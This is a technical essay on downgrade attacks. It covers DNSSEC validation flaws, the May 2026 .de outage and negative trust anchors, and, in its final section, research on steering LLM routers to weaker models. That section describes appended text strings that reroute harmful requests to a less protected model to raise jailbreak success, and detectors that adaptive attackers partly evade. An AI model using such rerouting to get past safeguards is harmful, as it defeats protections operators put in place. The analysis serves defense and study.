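Heftrig and colleagues presented their attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2022, and an argument about the cause followed on the operators' list. Shulman (2022) traced all the problems to algorithm agility, the ability to add and replace algorithms over time. With one algorithm or a fixed set, software would have been simpler to write and the attacks might not have worked. Shulman added that some recommendations for handling several algorithms were vague, and that others caused trouble even in bug-free software, for instance during a key change.

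The researchers' poster lists questions they believe the standard left open. Should a resolver accept records signed with an unknown algorithm? What should it do if it recognizes only some of a domain's algorithms, or if the keys in the parent and child zones do not match? Programs handled these cases differently, which the researchers took as a sign that developers had no shared understanding of the rules.

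Dukhovni (2022) answered that the downgrade to no validation came mainly from bugs and only secondarily from wording that left some of the resolver's duties implicit, since other resolvers supported the same algorithms and were not vulnerable. Dukhovni also defended algorithm agility because it had let DNSSEC move from signatures based on MD5, a hash function with serious weaknesses, to SHA-1 and then to algorithms 8 and 13, with a move to 15 expected some years later. In another message, Dukhovni wrote that use of the SHA-1 algorithms 5 and 7 had fallen to about 7% of its peak.

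Thomassen agreed with Dukhovni and called the cause "just bugs", but also wanted the standard to state explicitly that a reply is bogus if the resolver finds a supported algorithm in the DS records and no matching signature in the reply. Thomassen credited Nils Wisiol, another former member of the project, with discovering the faults at Google and Cloudflare. Shulman replied that the team knew of no contribution by either of them.

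The critics have the better argument about what caused the downgrade to no validation. Heftrig and colleagues recommend a fix that keeps agility. Under it, a resolver that supports at least one of the algorithms in the DS records must find a valid chain through such an algorithm or return SERVFAIL. They write that this would not limit the use of new algorithms. If the fix stops the attack and keeps agility, agility alone did not cause the attack. But calling the faults ordinary bugs is incomplete, because four big operators all got this wrong and both critics conceded that the text could have been clearer. A standard that has resolvers skip a check in one case needs to define that case precisely.

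Hallam-Baker and Dukhovni disagree about whether DNSSEC should prevent downgrades to the weakest algorithm. Hallam-Baker (2022) considered it a serious problem that resolvers are not allowed to reject a record for carrying only one of a domain's signatures, and suggested banning SHA-1 as a first step. Dukhovni called the behaviour "a feature not a bug". In this view, the designers meant DNSSEC to guarantee a valid signature in an algorithm that both sides accept, not necessarily the strongest one that both support. Domain owners therefore have to stop using weak algorithms and short keys, such as 512-bit RSA keys.

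That division of work is practical, but it makes a domain's safety depend on maintenance. After adding a strong algorithm, the owner still has to remove the weak one from both the zone and the DS records. Until then, an attacker who can break the weak algorithm can bypass the strong one. AI providers face a similar problem when they release a safer model but keep the old one available.

### A flaw in the standards themselves

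In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang, Bertino and colleagues (2025) turned rules from ten DNSSEC standards into a mathematical model and had software search it for attacks. The search found the algorithm downgrade again, and they present this as a check that their model could reproduce known attacks. Help Net Security, reporting on an early version in *Formal proofs expose long standing cracks in DNSSEC*, went too far in taking the result as proof that the fault lay in the protocol's design and not only in software. A model contains the rules as its builders read them, and Thomassen and Dukhovni agree that one could read this rule in a way that permits the attack.

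Their new attack is better evidence of a fault in the standards. It uses wildcards, the directory's catch-all entries. A signature record includes a count of the parts in the name that the owner originally signed. If the requested name has more parts than that, the resolver treats the answer as coming from a wildcard. It shortens the name to the stated length, puts an asterisk in front and checks the signature against the result. The standards set an upper limit on the count but no lower limit.

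Suppose the attacker owns the signed domain attacker.test.

1. The attacker signs an address for www.attacker.test but sets the count to 1. The resolver reconstructs the name as \*.test, which belongs to the parent zone. The signature still verifies, because the attacker signed exactly that name with the key for attacker.test. The resolver stores the wildcard as secure.
2. The attacker looks up some other name that does not exist under .test. The parent zone returns a genuine NSEC record for the gap around that name.
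3. A user asks for nope.test, which falls within the same gap. To save time, many resolvers may reuse stored NSEC records and wildcards instead of asking again. The resolver combines the two and returns the attacker's address, marked as authentic.

Unlike the downgrade to no validation, this attack makes the resolver mark a forged answer as validated. The attacker needs only a registered domain and no access to anyone's network. BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS all lacked the necessary check, so the flaw is hard to attribute to one programmer's carelessness.

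Several conditions limit the damage. This form of the attack works only for names that do not exist, and only under parents that use NSEC. Zhang and colleagues checked all 1,438 top-level domains in September 2026 and found 51 that met the requirements, while 91% used NSEC3. In a May scan of open resolvers, only 6% of those that validated answers also reused NSEC records in the way the attack requires. All four vendors have released fixes.

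Unbound blocked these three steps by checking the combined answer a second time, but it was vulnerable to a variant that again relied on an unknown algorithm. According to NLnet Labs' *CVE-2026-44690*, the attacker could use the same trick to forge a wildcard DS record that listed an unsupported algorithm. Unbound then treated nonexistent domains under the parent as real but unsigned, and accepted any records the attacker supplied for them. The defense against stripped signatures assumes that an attacker cannot forge a DS record, but a missing check on who may sign for a name made this possible without breaking any cryptography. Version 1.25.2 fixed the problem.

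The model also revealed ways to make resolvers refuse or deny correct answers. If a resolver stores verified and unverified data together, an attacker can use the Checking Disabled flag to insert a bad record, and ordinary users then receive SERVFAIL. Another attack requires an operator to have suspended validation for a domain. Some resolvers can keep using false proofs that a name does not exist after the suspension ends.

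### When the 2026 draft would treat a zone as unsigned

The July 2026 draft by Huque and colleagues, including Thomassen and Dukhovni, would specify more precisely when a resolver may skip validation. It defines two categories besides the UNIVERSAL algorithms, which are at first only 8 and 13.

- FORMERLY-UNIVERSAL algorithms were once UNIVERSAL, but support is declining or will soon. The list would start empty.
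- All others are NEVER-UNIVERSAL. They include experimental algorithms and those with limited support.

A signature in one UNIVERSAL algorithm would be enough only if the DS records list no FORMERLY-UNIVERSAL algorithm. Otherwise, the domain owner would still have to sign with every listed algorithm. The relaxation would help domains that use two DNS companies, because one company could test a quantum-resistant algorithm without the other having to adopt it.

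A resolver would treat the whole zone as unsigned if the zone's DS records list no UNIVERSAL or FORMERLY-UNIVERSAL algorithm. Otherwise, it would accept any valid signature.

| Algorithms in the DS records | Algorithms the resolver supports | Signatures in the reply | Verdict now | Verdict under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 only | 8 | Insecure | Insecure |
| 8 and 13 | 13 only | 8 | Bogus | Insecure |
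| 8 and 13 | 13 only | 8 and 13 | Secure | Insecure |
| 13 and 15 | 13 only | 15, because an attacker removed 13 | Bogus | Bogus |
| 8 and 13 | Both | None, because an attacker removed them | Bogus | Bogus |

In the second case, users can reach a domain that is currently unavailable to them through no fault of its owner. In the third, they lose protection they currently have, though a network attacker can't cause this. Huque and colleagues accept the loss because an operator who disables an algorithm everyone else supports should bear the consequences. They also argue that a domain with two DNS companies is only as secure as the weaker one, since its owner has chosen to let either company answer queries for it.

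The categories also affect how a domain moves off an obsolete algorithm. Suppose a domain moves from a company that signs with a FORMERLY-UNIVERSAL algorithm to one that uses algorithm 13. Resolvers that don't support the old algorithm already treat the domain as unsigned, and they start validating only once the owner removes that algorithm from the DS records. Resolvers that support both algorithms validate throughout. The protocol cannot determine when an algorithm has enough support to count as UNIVERSAL, so Huque and colleagues leave that decision to the standards community.

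The draft does not prevent the downgrade to the weakest algorithm. It requires validators to accept any valid signature, which the 2013 rule only strongly recommends. If Unbound's optional setting to require a signature in every listed algorithm were on, it would reject correct replies from domains that used the relaxed signing rule. Huque and colleagues warn domain owners who combine algorithms 8 and 13 to choose an RSA key long enough to resist attack, because algorithm 8 allows short ones.

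### Another resolver, the last hop and the registrar

Even a bug-free resolver cannot protect a device that responds to a refusal by asking the next resolver on its list and gets the forged answer there. In October 2024 Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, reported that about 42% of users had at least one validating resolver and about 34% had only validating ones. The difference, about 8% of users, had both validating and non-validating resolvers, so a refusal by one resolver may not protect them.

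DNSSEC use has changed little overall since. Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, quoted by CircleID, put the validation rate at 36% in 2025 and the share of domains with a signed delegation at 7%. In *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, Huston found large differences between networks. Comcast in the United States validated for 95% of its users, while some providers, including ones in Romania and Portugal, were turning validation off. Only 3% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names, because most very popular sites do not use DNSSEC. Huston suggested that the operators of these sites worry more about outages than about forged answers, partly because web certificates already make the sites hard to impersonate.

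DNSSEC cannot stop a device from querying another resolver, so whoever configures the device or its network has to ensure that every resolver on the list validates. Otherwise, adding a second resolver for reliability can remove the protection of the first.

The connection between the resolver and the device is another gap. APNIC notes that very few user devices check signatures themselves. The rest depend on the resolver's mark of authenticity, which an attacker can forge on an unprotected connection. Encrypting the connection prevents this, but the user still has to trust the resolver's operator. If the device returns to unencrypted DNS whenever encryption fails, an attacker can force that fallback by blocking the encrypted connection, much as POODLE's attackers blocked TLS. A device that checks signatures itself doesn't have to trust the connection or the operator.

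An attacker can also have the DS record removed through the normal process. Domain owners usually manage this record through a registrar, the company that registered the name for them. The registrar passes changes to the registry, which runs and signs the parent zone. An attacker who takes over the owner's registrar account can request the DS record's removal and point the domain at different name servers. The registry then signs a valid proof that the domain has no DS record. As their stored copies of the old record expire, resolvers start to treat the domain as unsigned and accept the attacker's answers.

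No resolver can detect this, because the proof is authentic and owners sometimes remove DNSSEC for good reasons. Preventing it depends on how the registrar protects its accounts and confirms changes. Weak DNS security can also put accounts at risk. In a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Dai showed that attackers could hijack accounts at major certificate authorities by poisoning DNS caches. A registrar that sends password resets by e-mail might be similarly exposed, since mail delivery depends on DNS.

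Removing the DS record is at least visible, because answers are no longer marked as authentic. But an intruder with access to the account can instead replace the record with the fingerprint of their own key. Resolvers then verify the forged answers and mark them as secure.

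## The .de outage of May 2026 and the cost of refusing

On the evening of May 5, 2026, many German websites became unreachable for about three hours, although the sites and the .de name servers were running. DENIC, the registry for .de, had changed one of the keys that sign its zone, and most of the new signatures did not verify. Validating resolvers followed RFC 4035 and returned SERVFAIL errors. To end the errors, the operators of several large resolvers switched off validation for all of .de.

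### Three keys with the same number

DENIC keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that sign data without releasing the private key. It regularly replaces the key that signs the zone's records. According to heise online's *Problems with .de domains*, DENIC published the new key on May 2 so resolvers could fetch it in advance, and began signing with it on May 5.

DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) traces the failure to an in-house program that DENIC put into operation in April. The program generated a separate key pair for each of the three HSMs, when it should have generated one pair and loaded it into all of them. It also gave all three pairs the same identifying number, 33834. All three HSMs produced signatures, but DENIC published only one of the public keys, so only about a third of the signatures matched it.

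DENIC's test environment had a single HSM, and the faulty program works correctly with one HSM. Three monitoring tools detected the bad signatures in the live zone, but DENIC did not process their alerts correctly, so nobody intervened quickly. DENIC's own check therefore failed open, raising an alarm while publication continued. The resolvers, which failed closed, were the first systems to block anything because of a bad signature.

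DENIC found no sign of an attack on its systems. It suspended further changes of this key. It also plans to validate part of the zone before publishing it, improve its alerts and prepare a faster switch to a valid backup. A review on miek.nl (2026) criticizes the final report for giving no timeline and for defining half of these measures only vaguely.

### Why domains without DNSSEC failed too

About 17.9 million domains end in .de, and webhosting.today (2026), citing ICANN data, estimates that 3.6% of them, or roughly 645,000, use DNSSEC. The outage also affected unsigned domains, although DENIC's *DNSSEC disruption affecting .de domains* (2026) described only signed domains as affected at the time. IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026), from a site that is hostile to DNSSEC and logs its failures, lists errors for amazon.de and spiegel.de, neither of which uses DNSSEC.

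An unsigned domain still needs its parent's signed proof that it has no DS record. When the signatures on .de's NSEC3 records failed, that proof failed too, and resolvers treated the referral to amazon.de as bogus. A domain owner who doesn't use DNSSEC avoids their own signing mistakes but can still be affected by the parent's.

The outage affected users differently. Resolvers that don't validate worked normally, and others still had correct records cached. IANIX saw google.de fail at 19:39 UTC. About two hours later, *de zone serving malformed RRSIGs over NSEC3* (2026), a message to a DNS operators' list, reported that google.de still resolved through Google's public resolver, but the sites of the German railway and Der Spiegel did not. According to webhosting.today, the monitoring company UptimeRobot recorded three to four times its normal evening volume of alerts, peaking at about 10,000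 a minute.

In *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) of Cloudflare, which runs the public resolver 1.1.1.1, point out that every .de domain would also have failed if DENIC's name servers had been unreachable. That is true of the DNS hierarchy in general, but on May 5 the servers were reachable, and non-validating resolvers got usable answers from them. The outage happened because validating resolvers rejected answers with faulty signatures.

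### The timeline

Accounts of when the outage began differ by almost half an hour. Cloudflare's resolver began returning errors at roughly 19:30 UTC, while DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026) puts the start at 19:57. The last entry below comes from Cloudflare's status updates, as copied in Pingoru's *Resolution Issues for .de Domains* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
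|---|---|---|
| May 5, about 19:30 | 1.1.1.1 starts to return errors for .de | Neuteboom and colleagues |
| 19:43 | First invalid signature with the new key in the archive of DNSViz, a DNSSEC testing service | heise online |
| 19:57 | Outage begins, by DENIC's count | DENIC |
| 21:28 | DENIC's status page describes signed domains as affected | DENIC |
| 22:08 | DENIC starts to distribute a correct zone | DENIC |
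| 22:17 | Cloudflare suspends validation for .de | Neuteboom and colleagues |
| 23:15 | DENIC has fully restored service, using the old key | DENIC, heise online |
| May 6, 12:40 | Cloudflare reports that it has ended the suspension | Pingoru |

Between 19:43 and 23:15, the signature on one record at the top of the zone kept switching between valid and invalid. The record needs a new signature each time the zone changes, and the signature was valid whenever the HSM with the published key happened to produce it. Heise online took the first valid signature, at 19:59, as a sign that DENIC had begun countermeasures, but DENIC's later explanation makes chance more likely.

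### Serving expired records

Errors at 1.1.1.1 jumped at 19:30 and then climbed for nearly three hours. As the resolver's stored .de records expired, it fetched new ones with bad signatures. The error count overstates the harm, because software often repeats a failed query three or more times.

Many users noticed nothing, because 1.1.1.1 can serve an expired record if it cannot get a valid replacement. RFC 8767 describes this practice, known as serving stale. The number of successful answers for .de stayed fairly stable during the outage, and Neuteboom and colleagues show that it would have fallen steadily without expired records.

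This fallback can return outdated records, but the resolver fetched them before the fault, so it did not have to accept any that failed validation. The fallback only helps with names that someone has recently looked up through the same resolver. An attacker who blocks new replies could also use it to keep sending users to an address that the domain's owner has since abandoned.

### Suspending validation for one zone

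At 22:17 Cloudflare went further and configured its resolver to treat .de as unsigned. The usual tool for this is a negative trust anchor, which names a zone where validation stops (Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues, *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors*, RFC 7646, 2015). The resolver then accepts answers from that zone and everything below it without checking signatures, and does not mark them as authentic. Cloudflare had no such feature, so it used an existing override rule with the same effect. Quad9, another public resolver, added negative trust anchors and later removed them, according to its *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026).

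When a resolver refuses to answer, users tend to blame the resolver and may switch to one that doesn't validate, so they lose protection for every domain. The argument for the tool is that an exception for one faulty zone keeps users on a resolver that still checks all the others.

Ebersman and colleagues attach conditions that keep the exception small:

- **Cause.** Trained staff must confirm that the failure comes from a mistake, and that the rightful owner still controls the domain. They should try to contact the owner, preferably before they act.
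- **Decision.** Software must never create the exception automatically.
- **Scope.** The exception should cover only the faulty zone and must not affect the zones above it.
- **Time.** It must expire by itself, and should last no more than a week. In BIND the default is one hour.
- **Removal.** The resolver should keep testing the zone and end the exception soon after validation succeeds. It should then delete the zone's stored records, since some may have arrived unchecked.
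- **Disclosure.** Operators should consider publishing current and past exceptions.

Cloudflare met several of these conditions. People made the decision, and the exception covered only .de, though this still removed protection from hundreds of thousands of signed domains. Cloudflare was slower to remove the exception. About an hour after installing it, Cloudflare reported in *NTA for DE installed on 1.1.1.1 around an hour ago* (Abley, 2026) that most .de servers, but not clearly all, were returning good signatures again, but it planned to speak to DENIC before removing the exception. The exception lasted about 14 hours, more than 13 of them after DENIC had restored service.

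Users probably gained little in return. DENIC had begun distributing a correct zone nine minutes before Cloudflare acted, and finished within the next hour. Cloudflare could not have known how soon the repair would arrive, but if it had made the exception two hours earlier and ended it the same night, it would have helped more people and exposed fewer.

Neuteboom and colleagues justify the choice with a remark from Cloudflare's incident room that no user looking up a .de name would prefer an error to an unvalidated answer. That is plausible for someone reading the news, but less so for a server delivering confidential mail or for a certificate authority, whose rules forbid accepting unvalidated answers for most checks.

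Quad9 objects to lasting exceptions, arguing in *DNSSEC NTAs* that they take pressure off the owner of a faulty zone. If some resolvers return an answer and others refuse, each side can blame the other and nobody repairs the fault. Quad9 also describes a prisoner's dilemma among resolver operators, in which strict operators look broken and lose users to lenient ones. It would like all large operators to give up exceptions together, but it still grants some itself until they do.

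### Could an attacker get the check switched off?

An attacker might cause a long outage to get operators to suspend validation. Carsten Strotmann raised this risk with Cloudflare on the operators' list a week after the .de outage. Strotmann had been unable to tell clearly from the outside whether an attack or a mistake had caused it, and warned that a premature exception on a resolver as popular as Cloudflare's could do widespread harm.

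How useful the trick would be depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who tampers with the traffic to one resolver causes failures only there, so a comparison with other resolvers exposes them. Someone who can use the registry's signing keys can sign forged records and doesn't need an exception. The danger comes from an attacker who controls a zone's name servers but not its keys. Every record they change fails validation everywhere, which can look like a botched key change, and a negative trust anchor would make resolvers accept the changed records. Other attackers could also exploit an exception they did not cause.

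Ebersman and colleagues suggest several ways to tell a mistake from an attack. Staff can check whether the records themselves have changed or only the signatures, and compare them with copies stored before the failure. An error that is the same on all of a zone's servers is more likely to be a mistake. But they add that no simple checklist is conclusive, and the .de outage supports this. The .de servers gave differing answers that changed from minute to minute, so the last test would have wrongly suggested an attack.

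Cloudflare relied mainly on people. In reply to Strotmann, Abley cited informal contacts at DENIC, signals from other operators and the guidance in RFC 7646. He added that senior executives had approved the decision. Strotmann wanted registries to announce publicly when they had ruled out an attack. Marco Davids of SIDN, the Dutch registry, answered that nobody could fully trust a registry's status page during an attack. Abley agreed, and noted that DENIC's page had depended on signatures that resolvers could not validate. He concluded that there was "no substitute for a functional personal network".

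Two months after the .de outage, on July 3, 2026, the operator of Albania's .al domain published a new key and withdrew the old one while the root zone's DS record still pointed to the old key. Cloudflare (2026) tried to reach the operator and failed, partly because the operator's contact addresses ended in .al. Three hours after the failure began, Cloudflare suspended validation anyway because it judged the fault to be public, confirmed and the same for every validating resolver. But an attack could also meet those conditions, and the outage had cut off the operator, who was best placed to say whether this was one.

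The .al operator then ended the errors by having its DS record removed from the root zone. This left all of .al unsigned, and it was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account that month. During the .de outage, the hosting provider ETH-Services also removed DNSSEC from its own main domain. This was very unlikely to have helped, because unsigned domains were failing too.

Pressure from users can have the same result without any single large outage. Many .gov and .mil domains had faulty signatures when Quad9 launched in 2017, and its many users in North American government offices demanded a fix or threatened to leave. Quad9 exempted both top-level domains entirely, and the exemptions lasted for years. Under its present rules, set out in *Negative Trust Anchors*, Quad9 grants an exemption only if it has received many complaints, risks losing many users, and believes the zone is faulty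 and not compromised. An attacker who causes a big enough outage satisfies the first two conditions, so only the third can stop Quad9 from exempting a compromised zone.

These cases are good evidence that a long outage can lead operators to switch off validation, at the resolver or at the source. None shows that an attacker has deliberately caused an outage to achieve this. DENIC found no intrusion, Cloudflare describes the .al failure as a key change gone wrong, and Quad9 blames inexperience, immature software and short deadlines for the trouble with .gov and .mil.

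### Telling users that the check is off

When Cloudflare suspended validation for .de, nothing in its answers clearly showed users that it had done so. The answers lacked the flag that marks validated data, but so do answers from unsigned domains. Before the suspension, a bug had also made 1.1.1.1's error messages suggest that the resolver could not reach DENIC's servers, when in fact the signatures had failed validation.

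For .al, Cloudflare added a code to each answer stating that a negative trust anchor was in effect. *Disclosure of Negative Trust Anchors in DNS Responses* (Farrokhi, Abley and Neuteboom, 2026), an Internet-Draft, specifies this code. It helps people diagnose what happened, but software must not process the answer differently because of it. The code is also unsigned, so an attacker on an unprotected connection can remove it. To refuse unvalidated answers, a mail server still has to check the signatures itself.

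### When refusal is what the attacker wants

Failing closed does not protect against attackers who want to stop a service rather than forge answers, and it may make their job easier. Anyone who could corrupt a top-level domain's signatures could reproduce the .de outage without flooding any servers.

KeyTrap, an attack that researchers published in 2024, overloads a resolver with validation work. A signature identifies its key by a short number, and several keys can share the same number, as the three .de keys did. If several published keys match, the resolver tries them in turn until the signature verifies or no keys remain. This keeps legitimate domains reachable when two of their keys share a number by chance.

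An attacker who owns a domain can abuse this rule without breaking any cryptography or intercepting any traffic. They publish many keys with the same number, attach many signatures that none of the keys can verify, and send the resolver a query for the domain. If there are 100 keys and 100 signatures, a resolver that tries every combination performs 10,000 checks before it can reject the answer. Meanwhile, it may be unable to answer other queries, including those for unsigned domains.

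The defense is to limit how many checks a resolver will attempt. This limit brings back some of the wrongful refusals the rule was meant to prevent, and may explain why some resolvers in SIDN Labs' test stopped after one invalid signature.

The same problem affects proposals to make resolvers more tolerant of faults. In April 2026 Michael Richardson suggested on a standards mailing list that a resolver should retry all of a domain's name servers before returning SERVFAIL, in case one of them has a valid answer. Surý (2026), in *A question regarding DNSSEC validation*, rejected the idea because an attacker who runs the name servers could then make the resolver send more and more queries. Retries can help an honest domain through a brief fault, but their number also needs a limit so that a hostile domain can't use up the resolver's capacity.

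## Model routers that can be steered to weaker models

A validating resolver can look up whether a domain's answers need a signature, but an AI service has no comparable record to consult when choosing a model. Its router usually decides from the text of the request, so whoever writes the text can influence the choice. Since January 2025, researchers have shown that they can push requests towards models that cost the operator more, or towards less protected ones, which is a downgrade attack.

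### How a router chooses

The best-studied routers choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. A small program reads the request q and estimates P(strong | q), the probability that the strong model would give the better answer. The operator sets a threshold α between 0 and 1. If P(strong | q) is at least α, the strong model answers; otherwise the weak one does. Raising α sends more requests to the weak model and saves money.

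An operator who wants an even split can score a sample of typical requests and set α to the median score. The sample has to resemble the real traffic. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found that a threshold based on ordinary chat questions sent about 98% of multiple-choice and maths questions to the strong model.

Most of the research uses four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project, which estimate the probability in different ways:

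- Similarity ranking finds past requests that resemble the new one and uses people's preferences between the two models' answers to them.
- Matrix factorization calculates a score for each model on the request and compares the two.
- A classifier based on BERT, a small language model, predicts which model will win or whether they will tie.
- A larger language model, with 8 billion parameters, predicts how well the weak model will do on a scale from 1 to 5.

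All four predict the quality of the answer. None estimates how dangerous the request is.

Other systems ask the cheapest model first and try a more expensive one only if the answer looks inadequate. Either way, the choice has to cost little, or it would use up the savings. Companies that sell routing say these can be large, and one of them, Martian, advertised savings of up to 98%. Small models also tend to reply faster, and a provider can use them to keep serving people who have used up their allowance of the best model.

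### The GPT-5 router and what replaced it

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, so users could ask for more thought and get it. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which replies they preferred and how often answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limits, a "mini" version of each model took over. The *GPT-5 System Card* calls the fast model gpt-5-main and its mini version gpt-5-main-mini.

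Either the router's estimate or a usage limit could therefore send a request to a smaller or faster model, and users could influence both. The router also failed without any attacker. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also planned to make it clearer which model was answering.

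*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security company Adversa AI, also from August 2025, that adding a few words to a harmful request made the router choose a weaker model, which complied. A harmful reply shows that the added words got past the safeguards, but it doesn't show which model replied. The model that receives the request also reads those words, so they could have changed its behaviour without changing the route.

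OpenAI has since removed most of this routing from ChatGPT. In December 2025 it made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, and stopped automatically sending their harder questions to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on people's preference for fast replies.

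According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users could turn automatic switching on or off by mid-2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that let a customer's administrators redirect reasoning requests from the router to a smaller model that used no credits. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that the Instant setting on Plus and Pro plans no longer switched to a higher thinking level for complex requests, even when the user asked, although ChatGPT could still switch automatically "for safety". A safety switch, such as one made after a classifier blocks a request, should increase protection, unlike a downgrade attack, which reduces it.

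According to the December version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users choose a model and a thinking level, and free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the smallest model in its family, although OpenAI told The Decoder that it was still better than the previous free default (*OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*). Business customers can still have ChatGPT add thinking automatically. Usage limits still cause fallbacks. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level.

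Steering a router matters more when the service chooses the model, or when the attacker is someone other than the user, because users who can pick a model from a menu don't need to trick a router to reach it. Many products for developers still choose the model automatically. Microsoft (2026) offers a router that chooses among 28 models based on signals such as complexity and task type. It accepts images but ignores them when choosing, so if the difficult or dangerous part of a request is in an image, the router chooses a model based only on the accompanying text.

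### Attacks that raise the cost

To get requests sent to the strong model, Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers with short, prewritten strings of text that they could add to any request. An attacker might do this to run up the operator's bill or to get an expensive model cheaply. If an app charges one cent a question because it expects to send most questions to a cheap model, and the strong model costs three cents, a user who always reaches the strong model gains two cents per question at the app's expense.

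With full knowledge of a router, the researchers redirected to the strong model between 73% and 100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak one, depending on the router and the type of question. No request moved from the strong model to the weak one. When they could practise only on a different router, they redirected between 16% and 82% of the multiple-choice questions. Telling the router to treat a request as difficult did not work well.

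They also tried 40 of the strings on commercial routers whose workings they did not know.

| Router | Requests that moved to a stronger model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 79% to 91% of those that had gone to the weak model | About 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 15% to 21% of those that had gone to the weak model | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | All of them with 9 of the strings, none with the others | More than 8 times as high when all moved |

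The attack could redirect fewer of NotDiamond's requests, because the service already sent 82% of unaltered requests to the strong model. The researchers left out a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to ignore their list of models. These tests date from 2024, so they don't show how well the same services would resist the attack today.

The added text changed the routers' decisions but rarely harmed the answers, since most models ignored it and answered the question. Shafran and colleagues suggest that developers build language models to cope with messy input but have not done the same for routers. The attack costs the operator money but doesn't remove any protection. The researchers mention that similar attacks might help someone evade safeguards, but they leave that for later work.

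### Attacks that reach a less protected model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied that question a year later with the same four routers. The strong model was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the weak one was Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers used 250 prompts, asking each of 50 harmful questions directly and in four disguised forms that other researchers had developed to get past a model's refusals. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

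Some attackers knew everything about the router, others could see only its scores, and the rest had no information about it. The full-knowledge attack worked directly on only one router, the larger language model.

| Router | Harmful replies with no rerouting | Attacker sees the scores | Attacker has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Matrix factorization | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
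| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Larger language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The attacks moved between 5.5% and 92.4% of prompts from the strong model to the weak one, with an average of about 33% across the nine combinations of router and attack. The paper's conclusion gives an average success rate above 80%, which must mainly reflect the attacks that raise cost.

The right-hand column probably overstates what a real outsider could do, because the researchers prepared the "no information" attack using the same four routers they then attacked. Both models are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current services.

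The baseline rates in the first column matter more than the attack. On its own, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The researchers set each threshold so that half the prompts went to each model, which put the combined rate at around 43% before any attack. A real service would have a different split, but any router that looks only at difficulty will send some harmful requests to the weak model even without an attack. The best attack added about 31 percentage points to a rate that was already about four times GPT-4o's.

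Steering requests to the weaker model was harder than steering them to the stronger one. Extra text tends to make a request look more complicated, and two of the nine attacks sent slightly more prompts to the strong model than before. The attacks also rerouted requests with longer disguises less often than plain questions, so someone who hides a harmful request in an elaborate story has less control over which model answers it.

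The same technique can harm an honest user by giving them worse answers. On a set of school maths problems, it lowered the score of the system with the matrix factorization router from 38 out of 100 to 15.1. For this attack, Zhang, Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts the user's request and adds text to it. Someone in that position could usually do worse things, such as changing the question. An attacker could more realistically plant the text in a document or web page, and Shafran and colleagues suggested further research on indirect attacks of this sort.

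### Detecting manipulated requests

One remedy is to filter out manipulated requests before they reach the router. Shafran and colleagues first tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For one router, a filter with a suitable limit caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they chose more natural-looking strings, the same limit caught none of those they tested.

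RerouteGuard, Zhang, Xu and colleagues' detector, uses a small model to judge whether a new request is of the same kind as each of four normal ones. It blocks the request if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. This takes about 0.009 seconds. In the tests, detection accuracy was close to 100%, and the paper gives the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On difficult but genuine questions, accuracy was 96%.

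The alternatives did much worse. Prompt Guard, a detector for other kinds of manipulation, also flagged nearly all normal requests, and Llama Guard, a general safety filter, did no better than chance. Having all four routers vote on the route had almost no effect, because text that worked on one router usually worked on the others.

RerouteGuard will probably perform worse in a real service than in its test. The manipulated requests in the test came from the same three methods as those in its training. All the questions were harmless, and the detector stopped an attack that sends simple questions to the strong model. The researchers did not repeat the test with the 250 harmful prompts, so they have not shown that the detector prevents a downgrade to the weaker model. More generally, *False Floors* (2026) reports that evaluations of safety routing become unreliable when requests differ from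 those in the test.

Attackers can also adapt. RerouteGuard still stopped every attempt by attackers who could see only scores, including the detector's. But attackers with full knowledge of both the router and the detector succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. This protection is much weaker than the guarantee a signature gives, especially if the attacker can try again.

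When few requests are manipulated, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than manipulated ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are manipulated and the detector catches them all. At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it also blocks about 2,500 harmless requests, or 25 for every manipulated one.

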